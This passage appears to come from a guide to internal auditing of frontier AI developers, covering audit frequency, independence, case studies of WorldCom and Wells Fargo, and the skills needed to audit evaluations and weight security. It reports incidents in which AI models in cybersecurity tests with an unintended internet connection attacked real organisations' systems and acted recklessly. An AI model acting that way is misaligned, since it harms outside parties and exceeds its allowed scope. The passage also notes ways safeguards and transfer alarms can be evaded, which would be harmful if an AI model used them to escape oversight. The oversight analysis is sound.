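Few audits require auditors to handle the weights. To find out who can copy them, auditors need the list of authorised accounts and the copying logs. They can check that the company released the same version it tested by watching an engineer compute a cryptographic hash of each version. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and if the two hashes match, the files are the same. Auditors might need the model itself to test it without safeguards or study its internal activity,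 but they can do both in a clean room.

A workable rule would let the auditors decide what evidence they need and the security team decide how to show it to them safely, with the board settling any dispute. If the board sided with the security team and the auditors could not get the evidence in another form, the auditors should follow Gomez and colleagues' recommendation to give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion. Delays could still make this rule fail. If the security team takes four months to build a clean room for a three-month audit, it has in effect refused access, so the company should build the room before the auditors need it.

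### How often to audit

The IIA does not specify how often auditors must review a particular area. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. AI developers can release several models between annual audits.

Gomez and colleagues' figure of about 110 days between major releases dates from 2024, and Anthropic's more recent pace was faster. In January 2026 it was still testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by 9 September it was also describing results from Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is five models in at most 36 weeks, or about one every seven weeks. Some were smaller updates than others, so the comparison with the older figure is imprecise, but each could have made an earlier finding out of date.

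| Type of audit | New models per audit, at one every seven weeks | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | About seven | Governance and stable systems |
| Quarterly | About two | Areas with a recent serious failure or rapid change |
| Ad hoc, taking six to eight weeks | About one during the audit itself | Unexpected incidents and new dangers |
| Continuous | None, if the checks run before each release | Controls that leave reliable digital records |

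An annual audit is adequate for checking, for example, whether the board receives the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. It is poorly suited to checking whether the current model's safeguards work, because the company may have replaced that model by the time the auditors report. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months even in their most comprehensive option, but their reviews assess only whether a company follows its framework.

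Gomez and colleagues found that quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. A formal audit can take several weeks, and the people who answer the auditors' questions are often those who run the safety tests, so auditing them four times a year could make the tests worse. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for cases such as a major control failure, after which auditors need to check more than once that the repair has lasted.

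Ad hoc audits respond to something unexpected, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards or a release without the required approval. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and normally provides only limited assurance. Its findings may come too late to affect the next release unless the board decides to wait for them. The board could agree in advance on the events that trigger a review, such as a model crossing a new capability threshold, so that the decision does not depend on whether an executive thinks the event is serious.

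Continuous auditing uses software to test controls automatically. At the fictional developer from the earlier examples, a program could check every hour whether each model available to customers was on the list of signed approvals. It would have found the unapproved coding model on the Thursday of its release, without anyone having to answer questions. However, the software is expensive to build, may collect sensitive data in one place and must itself be checked. Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress", in which each automated auditor needs another auditor. The auditors could also lose their independence. If the release team starts to rely on their program to catch its mistakes, the program becomes one of the company's controls, and the auditors would be checking their own work. They could avoid this by giving the program to the compliance team and auditing how that team uses it.

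Updating the audit plan takes much less effort than doing more audits, because it mainly requires the CAE's time. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for a frontier developer. They use an example from Anthropic to show how quickly an annual plan can become obsolete. In August 2025 the company reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but closely directed the operations, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

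### An example: security tests with an open internet connection

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, which involve retrieving hidden information from another machine. An outside evaluation company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and reports that neither knew about the open connection until that July, although the first incident had happened in January.

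The following example shows how internal auditors might have examined these tests before anyone knew about the incidents. It is hypothetical and was written with hindsight.

The auditors would first need criteria. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment was isolated, to state in the prompt what the model may and may not attack, and to monitor tests as they run. Auditors could use these practices as criteria in 2027, but applying them to tests from early 2026 would be unfair because Anthropic had not yet written them. For those tests, the auditors and managers could agree on a simpler standard that requires someone to check a test's isolation from the internet before it starts, and record the result, whenever the test's safety depends on that isolation.

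They would then ask for evidence of several kinds:

- the agreement with the testing partner, to see which company was responsible for closing the connection;
- the record of the check before each test;
- separate interviews with staff at both companies about who made that check;
- network logs from a sample of tests, to see whether any traffic had reached the internet;
- a complete list of tests, to compare with the list of those that staff had reviewed.

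The complete list of tests matters because a search can miss some of them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search overlooked a set of tests with internet access, which the company discovered in August only because it was collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. The discovery led the company to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Auditors who compared the first search with a full list of tests might have noticed the missing set sooner.

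The auditors might have reported that the company relied on its partner's test environments being isolated but could not show that anyone had verified this, and that logs from some tests showed connections to the internet. They would explain that neither company had clear responsibility for the check, and that a model without its usual safeguards could therefore attack real systems. They would recommend stopping the tests until somebody had verified the isolation, naming one person responsible for future checks, and blocking outgoing traffic by default. They would give the finding a high rating even if no model had attacked anyone yet.

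Auditors might well not have chosen to examine these tests. Anthropic acknowledges that an environment containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. In its large security effort in spring 2026, the company also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Auditors who ranked risks mainly by asking managers what worried them would probably have overlooked the tests too. They would have had a better chance if they had listed the assumptions the company's safety tests depended on and asked who had checked each one.

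This would have been a system-level audit and would have revealed little about the models' behaviour. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release tests had not warned of such a serious problem. A check of the network would not have revealed the problem either. But Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the auditors could have helped prevent the harm without understanding why the models caused it.

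Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Governance-level auditors could examine who approved those claims, what evidence that person had seen and whether anyone objected.

### A sample plan for one year

The plan below for the fictional developer assumes that the CAE has two auditors for model risk and that other staff audit the company's finances. Each of the two auditors has about 195 working days after holidays, training and administration. Gomez and colleagues suggest 100 days for the audit of cyber evaluations and 80 for the audit of incident response. The other numbers are invented.

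| When | Audit | Level | Main evidence | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | Isolation of test environments, including partners' | System | Agreements, records of checks, network logs | 50 |
| February to May | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | Model | Methods, results, interviews, selected tests repeated in a clean room | 100 |
| May to July | Access to model weights | System | Lists of accounts, approvals, copying logs | 60 |
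| July to October | Incident response | System | Procedures, past incidents, an unannounced exercise | 80 |
| November to December | Release approvals for the year | Governance | Release log, approvals, minutes, recorded objections | 40 |
| When necessary | One rapid review | Any | Depends on the event | 40 |
| All year | Follow-up of earlier findings and an automated check of release approvals | System and governance | Evidence of repairs, release and approval records | 20 |
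| **Total** | | | | **390** |

The auditors will examine the test environments first because they will repeat some of the cyber evaluations in the spring and should not do so in an environment that might be connected to the internet. They will audit release approvals last so that they can cover nearly all of the year's releases. Until then, the automated check should catch any release without a signature, although it cannot show whether the signer had read the results.

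The plan leaves out the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Gomez and colleagues would spend another 100 days on them, which this team does not have. Their short sample plan omits an audit of weight security, even though theft has one of the highest scores in their example list of risks. This developer has chosen to audit weight security instead of the classifiers. The CAE has to explain that choice to the board, which could pay for outside specialists to audit the classifiers or accept that no auditor will examine them that year.

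The chief audit executive (CAE) would review the plan with the board every quarter. If a new model crossed a threshold for biological weapons in April, the 40 days set aside for a rapid review would go to that model's evaluations and safeguards. A second emergency in August would take time planned for another audit. The CAE should then ask the board to postpone one audit openly. Shortening all of them would keep the plan looking complete, but might leave the auditors without enough evidence to support their conclusions.

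## Independence of the function and of the auditor

Even if the two auditors in the sample plan finish every audit on time, they could mislead the board because managers press them to soften a report or because they want a particular answer themselves. The profession treats pressure from managers as a threat to the independence of the audit function, and an auditor's own preference as a threat to that person's objectivity.

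The IIA defines independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair" the function's ability to do its work without bias. Independence depends on how the company has set up the function, for instance on who can dismiss the CAE or cut the budget. The IIA defines objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude" that lets auditors make judgements without compromise. Objectivity depends on the individual auditor's past work, friendships, financial interests and opinions.

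Independence of the function and objectivity of the auditor can each exist without the other. Suppose the fictional developer's CAE reports to the board and no manager can change the audit budget, but the auditor who reviews the cyber evaluations designed them last year. The function is independent, but the auditor is not objective. At another company, an auditor with no stake in the models is objective but reports to the head of research, who can end any audit that becomes awkward, so the function is not independent. The first company needs to assign the audit to someone else, while the second needs to change the reporting line, because a replacement auditor would still report to the head of research.

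A board can check independence on an organisation chart, but objectivity is harder to check because it is a state of mind. The IIA describes some common biases, such as overlooking mistakes in one's own work and making assumptions based on past experience. It also requires auditors to avoid or reduce conflicts of interest that are only apparent. Even an apparent conflict gives a manager who dislikes a finding a reason to dismiss it.

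### What the Standards require

The IIA's rules on independence mostly concern the board, and those on objectivity mostly concern the auditors. "The board" can mean its audit committee.

| Subject | What the IIA expects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, audit plan and budget | The board approves them | The board may approve too little money |
| Appointment and removal of the CAE | The board authorises both, and management gives its views | Management can make the job unpleasant enough that the CAE resigns |
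| The CAE's pay and performance review | Management asks for the board's views | Management can have the last word |
| Private meetings | The board periodically meets the CAE without managers, preferably every quarter | The CAE may still have little to say |
| Interference | The CAE reports it to the board, and confirms the function's independence at least once a year | The board can decide not to intervene |
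| An auditor's past work | Auditors do not assess activities they used to run, and the IIA presumes bias for 12 months | A conflict may last longer |
| Duties outside audit | The charter records them, and somebody else provides assurance on them | There is no limit on their number |

The rule on pay is the weakest of these rules. A finance chief who cannot dismiss the chief audit executive (CAE) may still be able to decide the CAE's bonus after consulting the audit committee, without having to follow its advice. To close this gap, the board has to reserve the decision for itself.

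The IIA's examples of interference include withholding records, supplying them late, restricting work the board has approved, and pressing auditors to suppress or change a finding. A budget cut also counts as interference if it leaves the function unable to do what its charter requires. When the CAE and senior management disagree about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could affect the function's work, the CAE must give the board the facts so it can consider intervening.

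The 12-month rule has a counterpart for CAEs who temporarily manage another area. An independent outsider must provide assurance on that area while the CAE manages it and for a year afterwards. The IIA says a year may sometimes be too short and asks the CAE to discuss this with the board.

### How companies arrange it in practice

The Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveys heads of internal audit every year. Its *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) reports online responses from the most senior internal auditor at each of 373 organisations, collected between 23 October and 2 December 2025. The organisations included 315 in the United States, 48 in Canada and 10 in the Caribbean, and about 100 were listed companies outside finance. Only about 2% of respondents worked in the information industry, so the results describe ordinary North American practice and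 may not fit AI developers.

The survey separates two kinds of reporting. Functional reporting covers the charter, the audit plan, and the chief audit executive's evaluation and pay. Administrative reporting covers day-to-day matters such as expenses and staff administration.

| Share of heads of audit who | All | Listed companies outside finance | Financial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report functionally to a board or audit committee | 85% | 95% | 95% |
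| Report administratively to the finance chief | 38% | 78% | 21% |
| Report administratively to the chief executive or equivalent | 35% | 9% | 47% |
| Have duties outside audit | 86% | 93% | 74% |
| Run enterprise risk management | 34% | 47% | 24% |
| Run the Sarbanes-Oxley programme | 31% | 80% | 15% |

The most important arrangement is for the CAE to answer to the board, and nearly all listed companies have this on paper. In the past year, 89% of CAEs attended every audit committee meeting. But at most listed companies the CAE reports administratively to the finance chief, whose department is usually the one that internal auditors examine most. The IIA prefers the CAE to report administratively to the chief executive, and sees a possible impairment of independence when auditors review an area run by another executive to whom the CAE reports.

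This advice suits an AI developer less well. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, helps approve releases, so a CAE who followed the IIA's preference would report to one of the people whose release decisions most need checking. A finance chief does not train models or approve their release, but knows better than anyone else at the company what a month's delay would cost. No executive is a neutral boss for this work, so the best a board can do is limit the administrative line to matters like expenses and holidays, and exclude the CAE's pay.

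The head of audit's extra duties are a more common problem than the reporting line. At four in five listed companies, the head of audit runs the Sarbanes-Oxley compliance programme, which is largely management's job. A developer that goes public and hires a typical head of audit should expect a proposal to do the same. Running the programme does not compromise an audit of model releases, but someone else would have to give the board assurance on the programme.

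### WorldCom

In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, exposed what was then thought to be the largest accounting fraud in history, despite their weak position there.

In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) divide WorldCom's fraud into exaggerated revenue and understated line costs, which were what the company paid other companies to carry its customers' calls. WorldCom recorded some line costs as capital spending, which accountants spread over several years, so its current profits looked larger than they were. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed the preparation of the accounts, according to the company's statement to the SEC. The external auditor, Andersen, gave the 2001 accounts a clean opinion.

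WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the irregularities in May 2002. The company fired Sullivan on 25 June, and the SEC accused it of hiding $3.8 billion in expenses (Pham and Healey, 2002).

Cooper reported administratively to Sullivan. When he learned what her team was examining, he asked her to postpone the audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chairman. If she had been able to report only to Sullivan, the finding would probably not have reached the committee. Her team could also search the accounting records directly, so it did not have to rely on his staff's explanations. It may also have helped that KPMG had replaced Andersen as external auditor on 16 May, because the outside accountants Cooper consulted had no earlier opinion of their own to defend.

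WorldCom soon took credit for its auditors' work, telling the Missouri Public Service Commission that its own internal auditors had discovered the problem and that the company had reported it to the authorities. This account obviously served the company's interests. But Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general who investigated for the bankruptcy court, blamed both the internal audit department and the audit committee in his final report, according to Nextgov's *WorldCom ills blamed on weak controls* (2004).

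Cooper's team at WorldCom found a fraud that Andersen had missed, but only after it had distorted more than a year of accounts. Until then, the team had mostly audited operations and left the accounts to Andersen. A determined auditor with access to one director was enough to expose the fraud, but finding it early would have required an independent audit plan that covered the finance department from the start, which WorldCom did not have.

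### Wells Fargo

The internal audit function at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had much of what WorldCom's lacked. David Julian, the chief auditor, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and had about 1,100 staff. Under their charter, the auditors had to check that the bank managed the risk of fraud and that its pay schemes encouraged proper behaviour.

Meanwhile, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals were opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concludes that the auditors knew about the misconduct and failed to test the controls that should have prevented it. Julian had read about it in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013 and raised it with a committee of managers that October. From 2014 to 2016, that committee almost always ranked sales practices among the bank's five highest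 risks.

Only one audit planned in those three years would have directly covered account opening in branches. In October 2015 the auditors removed sales practices from its scope. Julian testified that he did not find out until March 2016. He had told the audit committee in July 2015, November 2015 and February 2016 that the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. The committee had therefore approved an audit of sales practices that the auditors never did.

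The auditors did "business monitoring", which means following reports about a business without testing its controls. Julian argued that this was normal practice while the bank was changing the controls. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, replied that if this were an excuse, auditors might never test a process that kept changing. Auditors at an AI developer could easily use the same excuse, because the safeguards there are always changing.

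The OCC also found that Julian had given the board false comfort. In May 2015 he told its risk committee that several audits had found nothing systemic. That October his department decided that the bank's management of sales-practice risk needed improvement but did not tell the board. Julian argued that he did not have to repeat what others had already reported. The Comptroller rejected this argument because it would let a chief auditor avoid the duty to report a problem by pointing to somebody else who knew about it.

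The findings about Paul McLinko, who was in charge of auditing the retail bank, concern independence more directly. He wanted the retail bank's managers to see his team more as a partner than an auditor, and he promised their head that the committee reports would contain no surprises. The final version of one audit report included changes that Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer, had made to the draft. McLinko also kept her informed about his meetings with regulators. The OCC called this a failure to maintain independence. In the IIA's terms it was mainly a loss of objectivity, because McLinko had a separate reporting line but chose to be accommodating.

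In January 2025 the OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both appealed to a federal court, but that April the OCC (2025) settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000 and issued orders restricting their future conduct. The settlements ended the appeals, so no court decided whether the findings were right. The agency later settled its last Wells Fargo case, against Russ Anderson, without a fine but restricted her from working in banking (American Banker, *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*).

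Julian gives his side in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*. He regards the small settlement as a win and believes the OCC pursued him to distract from its own poor supervision. The agency admitted in 2017 that it failed to act in time. Julian also points to a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the problem and that focusing on the auditors gave managers a "free ride". McLinko's lawyers say he did nothing wrong.

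The examiner had a point, because the auditors did not set the sales goals. But the audits had a gap whether or not the OCC treated Julian fairly. In September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say they had tested for this sort of activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did."

Julian's reporting line did not help the directors, because the reports that reached them were reassuring. It mattered more that the auditors could drop the most important part of an approved audit without the committee's knowledge, and that the managers under audit could influence the draft report. A committee can guard against omissions by comparing each finished audit with the approved plan and asking what is missing. To limit managers' influence, it can ask for a record of every change they requested to a draft, and move auditors between departments before they become too friendly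 with the people they audit.

Julian and McLinko argued that only the IIA's Standards should apply to them. The Comptroller disagreed, calling the Standards a baseline for auditors in general, and judged the two auditors mainly by the OCC's stricter rules for banks. An AI developer's auditors have no comparable industry rules, so the developer has to work out how the Standards apply to difficult cases.

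### An auditor who built the evaluations

Suppose an engineer who built the fictional developer's biological-weapons evaluations joins the audit team in January 2027. Under the IIA's rule, the engineer is presumed biased and should not assess those evaluations until January 2028. At one new model every seven weeks, the company will have run the evaluations on about seven more models by then. It may still be using them, and the engineer may still be biased in their favor.

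The CAE should therefore ask whether the company still uses anything the engineer built, as well as how long ago the engineer left. If it does, another auditor should review it. The engineer can still explain the tests to that auditor, as any member of the evaluation team would in an interview, and can audit something unrelated, such as access to model weights. If nobody else on the audit team understands the tests, the IIA suggests having an outsider perform or supervise the audit.

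Advice creates a milder form of the same problem. If the auditors helped the evaluation team design a test, the CAE must confirm that the advice does not compromise a later audit and staff that audit accordingly. Auditors can safely suggest that the team keep better records, but if they chose the score at which a model counts as dangerous, they would later have to judge their own threshold.

Wanting a particular job next can also bias an auditor. An auditor who hopes to join the research team may not want to embarrass its leader. The 12-month rule covers only past responsibilities, but this is still a conflict of interest under the IIA's general definition, so the CAE should ask auditors about their career plans before assigning them to audits.

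### An auditor paid in shares before a flotation

Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares, which may become far more valuable when the company goes public. Suppose an auditor holds 20,000 shares in a company that expects to go public at $100 a share. In the weeks before the offering, the auditor finds that the safeguards on the company's main product don't work. If the news delays a release and lowers the share price by 5%, the auditor loses $100,000. If the auditor keeps quiet and the problem becomes public two years later, the auditor may already have sold the shares.

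The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) warns that investments can create a real or apparent conflict of interest, but it does not ban auditors from owning shares. It tells the chief audit executive (CAE) to take precautions when designing pay and bonuses. Its usual remedy of assigning another auditor would not work at a technology company, because everyone on the team probably has shares. The CAE has them too, and would have to disclose the conflict to directors who may also be shareholders.

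Owning shares may give auditors a reason to be careful, since a disaster would ruin the share price. This reason is weaker for frontier model risk than for accounting fraud, because the price would reflect harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company had to pay for it or lost business. Requiring auditors to keep their shares for several years would reduce the temptation to stay quiet until the offering, but the price would still not reflect the rest of the harm.

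Paying auditors in cash is simpler. Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and a board could apply the same principle to its CAE. It would have to offer a high salary, because a good candidate would give up shares that colleagues receive. Cash would not guarantee objectivity either, because an auditor may fail to challenge managers even without a clear financial motive. At Wells Fargo, the OCC's lawyers failed to prove that the auditors had gained financially from their conduct.

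### A CAE who also runs risk management

Almost half of the heads of audit at listed companies outside finance also run enterprise risk management, so a developer might reasonably consider this arrangement normal. It can save money, and the head of audit may know more about the company's risks than anyone else.

If the chief audit executive (CAE) also manages AI risk, the IIA's rules require the internal audit charter to describe both jobs and the safeguards between them. If the risk work is subject to audit, the board must get assurance on it from elsewhere, such as a competent outside firm that reports to the board independently of the CAE. If the CAE's risk job is permanent, the board will need this assurance indefinitely.

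How much this matters depends on what the risk job includes. A CAE who keeps a list of risks to office leases and suppliers could still lead an audit of model releases. But if the CAE sets the capability thresholds in the safety framework, or advises on whether a model has crossed one, the outside firm has to audit those decisions. The internal auditors could not then examine the part of the company where the board most needs them. A small developer that can afford only one such person should probably make that person its head of risk, admit that it has no internal audit of frontier model risk, and hire outsiders to audit that risk.

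### A finding that would delay a release

Three days before a launch, the auditors find that the evaluators tested a different version of the model from the one the company is about to release. The product manager is unhappy and asks for changes to the report. Some of the changes would improve the report, and others would interfere with the audit.

| What the manager asks for | What the auditors should do |
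|---|---|
| Correct the number of tests from 12 to 14 | Check the records and correct it if the manager is right |
| Add that the two versions differ only in their response speed | Include the explanation, and ask for evidence before relying on it |
| Describe the finding as minor | Keep their rating unless the manager offers new evidence |
| Leave out model versions and report only on the signatures | Refuse, and tell the board if the manager persists |
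| Send the report after the launch | Refuse, and tell the board before the launch |

The last request resembles Sullivan's to Cooper. If the auditors agreed to it, the directors could no longer use the finding to decide whether the launch should go ahead. The request can still sound reasonable, because the manager is not asking the auditors to change a word. Even if the auditors cannot finish a polished report in three days, the CAE can telephone the committee chair, explain what they know and what they have not yet checked, and let the directors decide whether to ask management to wait.

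Objectivity also protects the company from auditors who want AI development to slow down and may treat a clerical mistake as proof that a model is dangerous. The IIA requires auditors to weigh all the relevant circumstances, including those that favour management. If two versions of a model differ only in their label, the auditor should report that as clearly as a real difference.

### Founders with voting control

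The IIA's rules depend on the board being able to protect the auditors from management. That protection is doubtful where the managers are also founders whose votes can remove the directors. Even if a founder never threatens the CAE, directors who owe their seats to the founder may be slow to authorise an audit that the founder would dislike.

In such a company, the CAE must document how the governance structure limits the function's independence and what safeguards might help. At Anthropic, the CAE would have to consider whether the directors elected by the trust could protect the function if the founders objected. In an honest annual statement, the CAE might report that the function had met no interference, but that its protection depended on people the founders could outvote on some questions.

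A board can be weak even when the chief executive lacks voting control. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, did not own a majority of its shares. Yet Breeden, the company's court-appointed monitor, concluded in his report *Restoring Trust* that its board had "consistently ceded" power to him. A CAE should therefore look at what the directors have done as well as who elected them. It would be encouraging if they had ever refused the chief executive something important.

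Founders who want credible auditors can limit their own power in advance. They could give the CAE a fixed term and allow only the independent directors to end it early. They could also require the company to tell its trustees or shareholders when a CAE leaves and why. Founders with enough votes might be able to reverse these rules, but they would have to do so openly.

### Audit committee or safety committee

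Some AI developers have a separate board committee for safety, and its members may understand the models better than the audit committee does. The IIA permits either committee to oversee internal audit, because its definition of the board covers any governing body with the relevant authority. If several bodies share that authority, the CAE can report to more than one.

At a listed company, an audit committee has independent members and experience in dealing with auditors. But it also oversees the accounts, and it may not know what to ask about a dangerous-capability evaluation. A safety committee would probably ask better questions and act sooner, but it may take part in the decisions under audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can delay or halt a release. If it had let a release go ahead on poor evidence, auditors whose budget it controlled would have to criticise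 it.

The safer arrangement is for the audit committee to control the CAE's appointment, pay, plan and budget, and for both committees to receive every report on model risk without cuts or softening. At Wells Fargo, Julian spoke to both the audit committee and the risk committee, and neither got an accurate account of what his department had tested. Both committees should therefore receive the same written list of what the auditors planned to test, what they tested and what they left out. If the committees disagree about a finding, the CAE should take it to the full board.

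## The skills an audit team needs

Independence lets auditors tell the board what they have found, but auditors who do not understand dangerous-capability evaluations may miss the flaws in a bad one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the subjects AI auditors need to know: AI, statistics, data science, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance, law and the effects of AI on society. Few people know all of these well, and the list is too general to help a chief audit executive (CAE) decide whom to hire. Working out what the auditors would have to judge in a particular audit is more useful.

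### Auditing a dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose the fictional developer's evaluators report that a new model gives novices "no significant help" with a dangerous biological procedure. To find out whether the board can rely on that report, the auditors have to make five judgements.

| What the auditors must judge | A question they might ask | Training it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The threat scenario | Does the test cover the steps that would stop a real attacker? | Biology |
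| Whether the test drew out the model's full ability | How many attempts did the model get, and with what tools? | Machine learning |
| The statistics | Could a study of this size have detected a dangerous difference? | Statistics |
| The safeguards | Would they stop someone who kept trying? | Security and machine learning |
| The decision record | What had the person who approved the release read? | Audit |

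The threat scenario is the evaluators' account of who might cause harm and how. An evaluation might consist of several hundred written questions about viruses, even though the hardest part for a novice is laboratory technique. A machine-learning researcher could confirm that the evaluators graded every answer correctly and still not know that the questions were the wrong ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect a test's construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to) and its ecological validity (whether its conditions resemble real ones). In this example, only a biologist can judge either kind of validity.

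Evaluators draw out a model's full ability by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Suppose a model completes a task on 5% of its attempts. If the evaluators try once, the model will probably fail and look harmless. If an attacker tries 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. A machine-learning researcher would know to ask how many attempts the evaluators made, and whether the model was unable to do the task or only refused. Auditors who want to run more attempts themselves need computing power as well as skill. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more computing power allows more extensive testing and more confident findings.

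"No significant help" is a statistical statement, and it can mean very little. Say the evaluators gave the model to 20 novices and only a search engine to 20 others, and the true success rates are 50% and 25%. The model doubles a novice's chance of success, yet a study of this size would usually miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group should be about

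*n* = (1.96√(2 × 0.375 × 0.625) + 0.84√(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5))<sup>2</sup> / (0.5 − 0.25)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 58

Here 0.375 and 0.625 are the average rates of success and failure, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. The auditors do not need to remember the formula, but one of them must know to ask for the calculation.

To judge the safeguards, the team needs someone who thinks like an attacker. A classifier might block every request the evaluators wrote but let the same requests through when they are translated into another language or split across several messages. Security testers look for such gaps as part of their job.

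An ordinary auditor is the best person to examine the decision record. They would notice if the head of safety signed the day before the final results arrived, or if an evaluator objected and nobody replied. But if the minutes record that the study found no significant help, the same auditor may mistake this for good news. The specialists therefore have to read the important documents in the record as well as the technical reports.

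### Auditing the security of model weights

An audit of who can copy a model's weights relies mainly on account lists, approvals and logs, which IT auditors already know how to check. They would need a security engineer to judge whether those logs would record a skilled thief's activity, and whether the network has an exit that nobody monitors.

The team for this audit also needs some knowledge of machine learning, though not of biology, to know what to look for. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Engineers often compress models to cut running costs, and at half a byte per parameter this one would take up 500 gigabytes. An alarm for transfers of more than a terabyte would catch the original but miss the compressed copy, which may be nearly as capable. An outsider can also copy some of a model's ability without touching the weights. *Audits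 Need Access, Data, and Compute* notes that people with ordinary customer access can "distill" a frontier model, which means training another model on its answers.

### The competence rule

The IIA's Standards require each auditor to have or obtain the skills for their own job, but not all the skills described here. The CAE must ensure that the function as a whole has or obtains the skills it needs for the services in its charter. Auditors may take on only work for which they have, or can attain, the necessary skills. A CAE whose staff do not understand evaluations can therefore train or hire someone, bring in outside specialists, or decline the work. Misrepresenting one's competence breaches the Standards, which list it as discreditable behaviour.

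Whether a team "can attain" a skill is a matter of judgement. An auditor can learn how the release software works while planning the audit, but can't learn virology in that time. A chief audit executive whose team lacks such expertise can still audit the approvals and records, provided the report makes clear that nobody on the team could judge the threat scenario.

A function can show that it follows the rule by listing the skills its audit plan requires, comparing them with those of its staff, and working out the training and budget needed to close the gaps. The team that carries out the external assessment every five years must include at least one Certified Internal Auditor, but the company need only consider whether the assessors have experience of its industry. Experienced bank auditors could therefore conclude that a developer's audit function meets the Standards even if none of them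 could tell a good evaluation audit from a bad one. The IIA also accepts assessments that three or more organisations in the same industry carry out in rotation, which would provide assessors who know the subject if rival developers were willing to show one another their audit files.

### Guidance and credentials for auditing AI

The IIA published an AI Auditing Framework in 2017 and revised it in September 2024. The full text, which the IIA also publishes in Portuguese as *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), tells auditors to start by finding out where their organisation uses AI, and suggests asking the IT department. It then covers how the board should govern AI, how managers should run it, and how internal auditors can advise on it or provide assurance. The checklist at the end includes questions such as whether the organisation has an acceptable use policy, whether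 the finance department tracks the return on AI projects, and whether someone tests each system before and after it goes live.

Auditors at a frontier developer could use the parts of the IIA's framework on access, cybersecurity, suppliers and testing, but the IIA wrote it for organisations that use AI. Its list of possible harms includes bias, loss of privacy, misinformation, copyright infringement and environmental damage, and its checklist has no item on dangerous capabilities or stolen model weights. In one of its examples, an organisation whose supplier does not disclose its training data solves the problem by switching suppliers, which a frontier developer cannot do for models it trains itself.

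According to the framework, training and tools are scarce, auditors may need outside help with technical matters such as deciphering algorithms, and they will probably be able to provide only limited assurance. On its website, the IIA (2024) describes the framework more confidently, as emphasising "reasonable assurance".

The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* describes four questionnaires that the IIA had added for its members by August 2026. One helps an audit committee check whether the audit plan covers AI, and another helps risk managers assess how well management handles AI risks. The other two help auditors examine the board's oversight and management's controls. The descriptions do not mention companies that build frontier models. A developer's audit committee could use the first questionnaire, but it should make sure that "AI-related coverage" includes more than internal uses of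 AI, such as the sales team's use of chatbots.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides the 90 questions between AI governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%) and audit tools and techniques (21%). Several topics would be useful for auditing an AI developer, including testing techniques, threats specific to AI, access management and incident response. But none of the 23 tasks on ISACA's list mentions dangerous-capability evaluations or the theft of weights, and many are written for a company that is adopting AI, such as checking that models fit its business objectives. Someone who passed could audit how a developer approves changes to its models, but would not have learned from the exam how to judge whether 50 attempts at a hacking task were enough to test a model.

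So neither the framework nor the credential covers frontier model risk. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several levels and specialty endorsements. The programme is meant for outside auditors, but a CAE could use the same specialties to guide hiring.

### What surveys show about readiness

An auditor who uses AI to draft reports every day may not know how to audit an AI model, and most survey questions about AI readiness are not about auditing AI.

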